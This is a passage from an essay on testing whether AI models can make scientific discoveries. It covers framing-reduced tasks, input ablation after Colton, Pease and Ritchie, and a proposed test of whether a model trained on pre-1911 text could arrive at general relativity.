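### Tests with less of the frame

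Evaluators could measure how well agents frame problems by giving groups of agents the same problem with different amounts of framing. For the fine-tuning script, one group would receive the full task. A second would be told only that fine-tuning is too slow, and would get no timing program. A third would get the laboratory's records and a request to find what is holding back its research. If most agents in the third group also found and fixed the slow script, evaluators would have evidence that the agents can identify the problem themselves, which the original task doesn't test.

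Scoring gets harder as people specify less of the task. An agent with access to a laboratory's records might discover that half of the fine-tuning runs are unnecessary and recommend cancelling them. That could save more time than any faster script, but a program that times the script would give the agent a score of 0. Experts would have to judge the value of each answer, and they would also need to see human researchers' answers to the same vague request.

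Evaluators could also log everything people contribute during a project. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of AI research tasks, which would separate "writing experiment code" from "deciding what experiment to run next". With such a list, evaluators could record which of the six choices each human message affected. Counting the messages would be misleading, since a single hint, like the one AlphaEvolve received about Nikodym sets, can matter more than pages of other advice. A project log also leaves out what people contributed through the model's training.

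Evaluators should also report every run. Someone has to define what counts as a run before the work begins, as Fujimura's cancelled run shows. Otherwise an evaluator can describe a failure as a test of the equipment.

In *The Effect of Input Knowledge on Creativity* (2001), Simon Colton, Alison Pease and Graeme Ritchie addressed the suspicion that a program's builders have already given it the answer. They compared the valuable results a program produces with and without a particular piece of its input. If removing a piece eliminates one famous result and no others, the builders probably tuned the input to get that result, so evaluators can discount it.

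The method would have been useful for BACON, whose input was small enough to vary one item at a time. But all of AM's arithmetic depended on CANONIZE, so a simple count of lost results would make that operation look like a very productive piece of knowledge, even though AM used it only once.

Removing an idea is harder with a language model, because the idea can appear in thousands of training documents under different names, and retraining the model without it may cost as much as the original training. It is also unclear what counts as already implied by the input, since every theorem follows from its axioms. Removing everything written after a certain date is more practical, because documents are usually dated.

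### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. Albert Einstein completed that theory, which describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, in 1915. Success would be hard to explain as memory of the answer, which is a great advantage over most tests of rediscovery.

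The training data would still include much of the question and the tools for answering it. By the end of 1911, a physicist could read Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity and Hermann Minkowski's geometry of spacetime. Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had published the mathematics of curved spaces that Einstein later used. Einstein had also argued in print that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and in 1911 he used this to predict that the sun bends starlight, though by half the correct amount.

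An earlier cutoff date leaves the model more to discover. A model with data up to 1904 would have to find special relativity too. One with data up to 1913 could read the draft theory that Einstein wrote with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, which already described gravity through the geometry of spacetime but had the wrong equations. Running the test with several dates would show how much earlier work the model needs, which is close to what Colton, Pease and Ritchie had in mind.

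Someone would also have to write the prompt, and could give away almost any amount of the answer.

| Prompt | What the model still has to find |
|---|---|
| Use Ricci and Levi-Civita's mathematics to find how matter curves spacetime. | The equations |
| Find a theory of gravity that fits special relativity and explains the orbit of Mercury. | The idea of curvature, the mathematics and the equations |
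| What is wrong with Newton's theory of gravity? | The conflict with relativity and the evidence that matters, as well as everything above |
| Choose a problem in physics that deserves ten years' work. | The question too |

The first prompt is a hard exercise for an expert. David Hilbert, one of the best mathematicians of the time, heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory in the summer of 1915 and had nearly the same equations as Einstein by November. Only the last prompt would test the ability to choose a problem.

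Even mentioning Mercury gives a large hint. Astronomers had known since 1859 that its orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and by 1911 they put the difference at about 43 seconds of arc per century. But many thought dust near the sun was responsible, and physics had many other unexplained measurements. An examiner who mentions Mercury has already chosen the right measurement to explain, just as BACON's builders chose the right two columns.

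The examiner also has to decide what counts as success. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström produced a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity but predicted that Mercury's orbit would turn by about 7 seconds of arc per century in the wrong direction. A model that produced Nordström's theory would fail Hassabis's test, even though it would have done better than almost every physicist alive in 1911.

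A model trained only on text from before general relativity could fail to derive the theory because it had too little training data. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained a family of models called Ranke-4B on historical text, with cut-off dates starting at 1913. They used about 80 billion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion, nearly 200 times as many. A model trained on so little text may be unable to follow a long argument in physics, regardless of its ability to make discoveries. Its builders could add text generated by a modern model, but that text might include ideas from general relativity.

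Text from after the cutoff date can also leak into the training data. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931. They found that an earlier version contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. Such leaks can happen because libraries sometimes record the wrong year for a document, and because later editions of old books contain new introductions. A single modern introduction to Einstein's early papers could invalidate the 1911 test.

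In a small-scale test in 2026, Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and described to it some of the experiments that led to quantum theory and relativity. Its answers were usually confused, but it occasionally wrote that light comes in definite quantities of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. These sentences are striking from such a model, but Hla knew which experiments had turned out to matter, and a reader who knows modern physics can spot a correct sentence among many muddled ones more easily than a physicist in 1900 could have.

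Examiners could reduce this influence by drawing a hundred unsolved problems at random from journals published in 1911, including problems that turned out to be unproductive. They would ask the model which ten it would work on, and why, before showing it any of the experiments that later proved important. Historians could then compare its choices with what happened over the next 20 years and with the problems physicists chose at the time.
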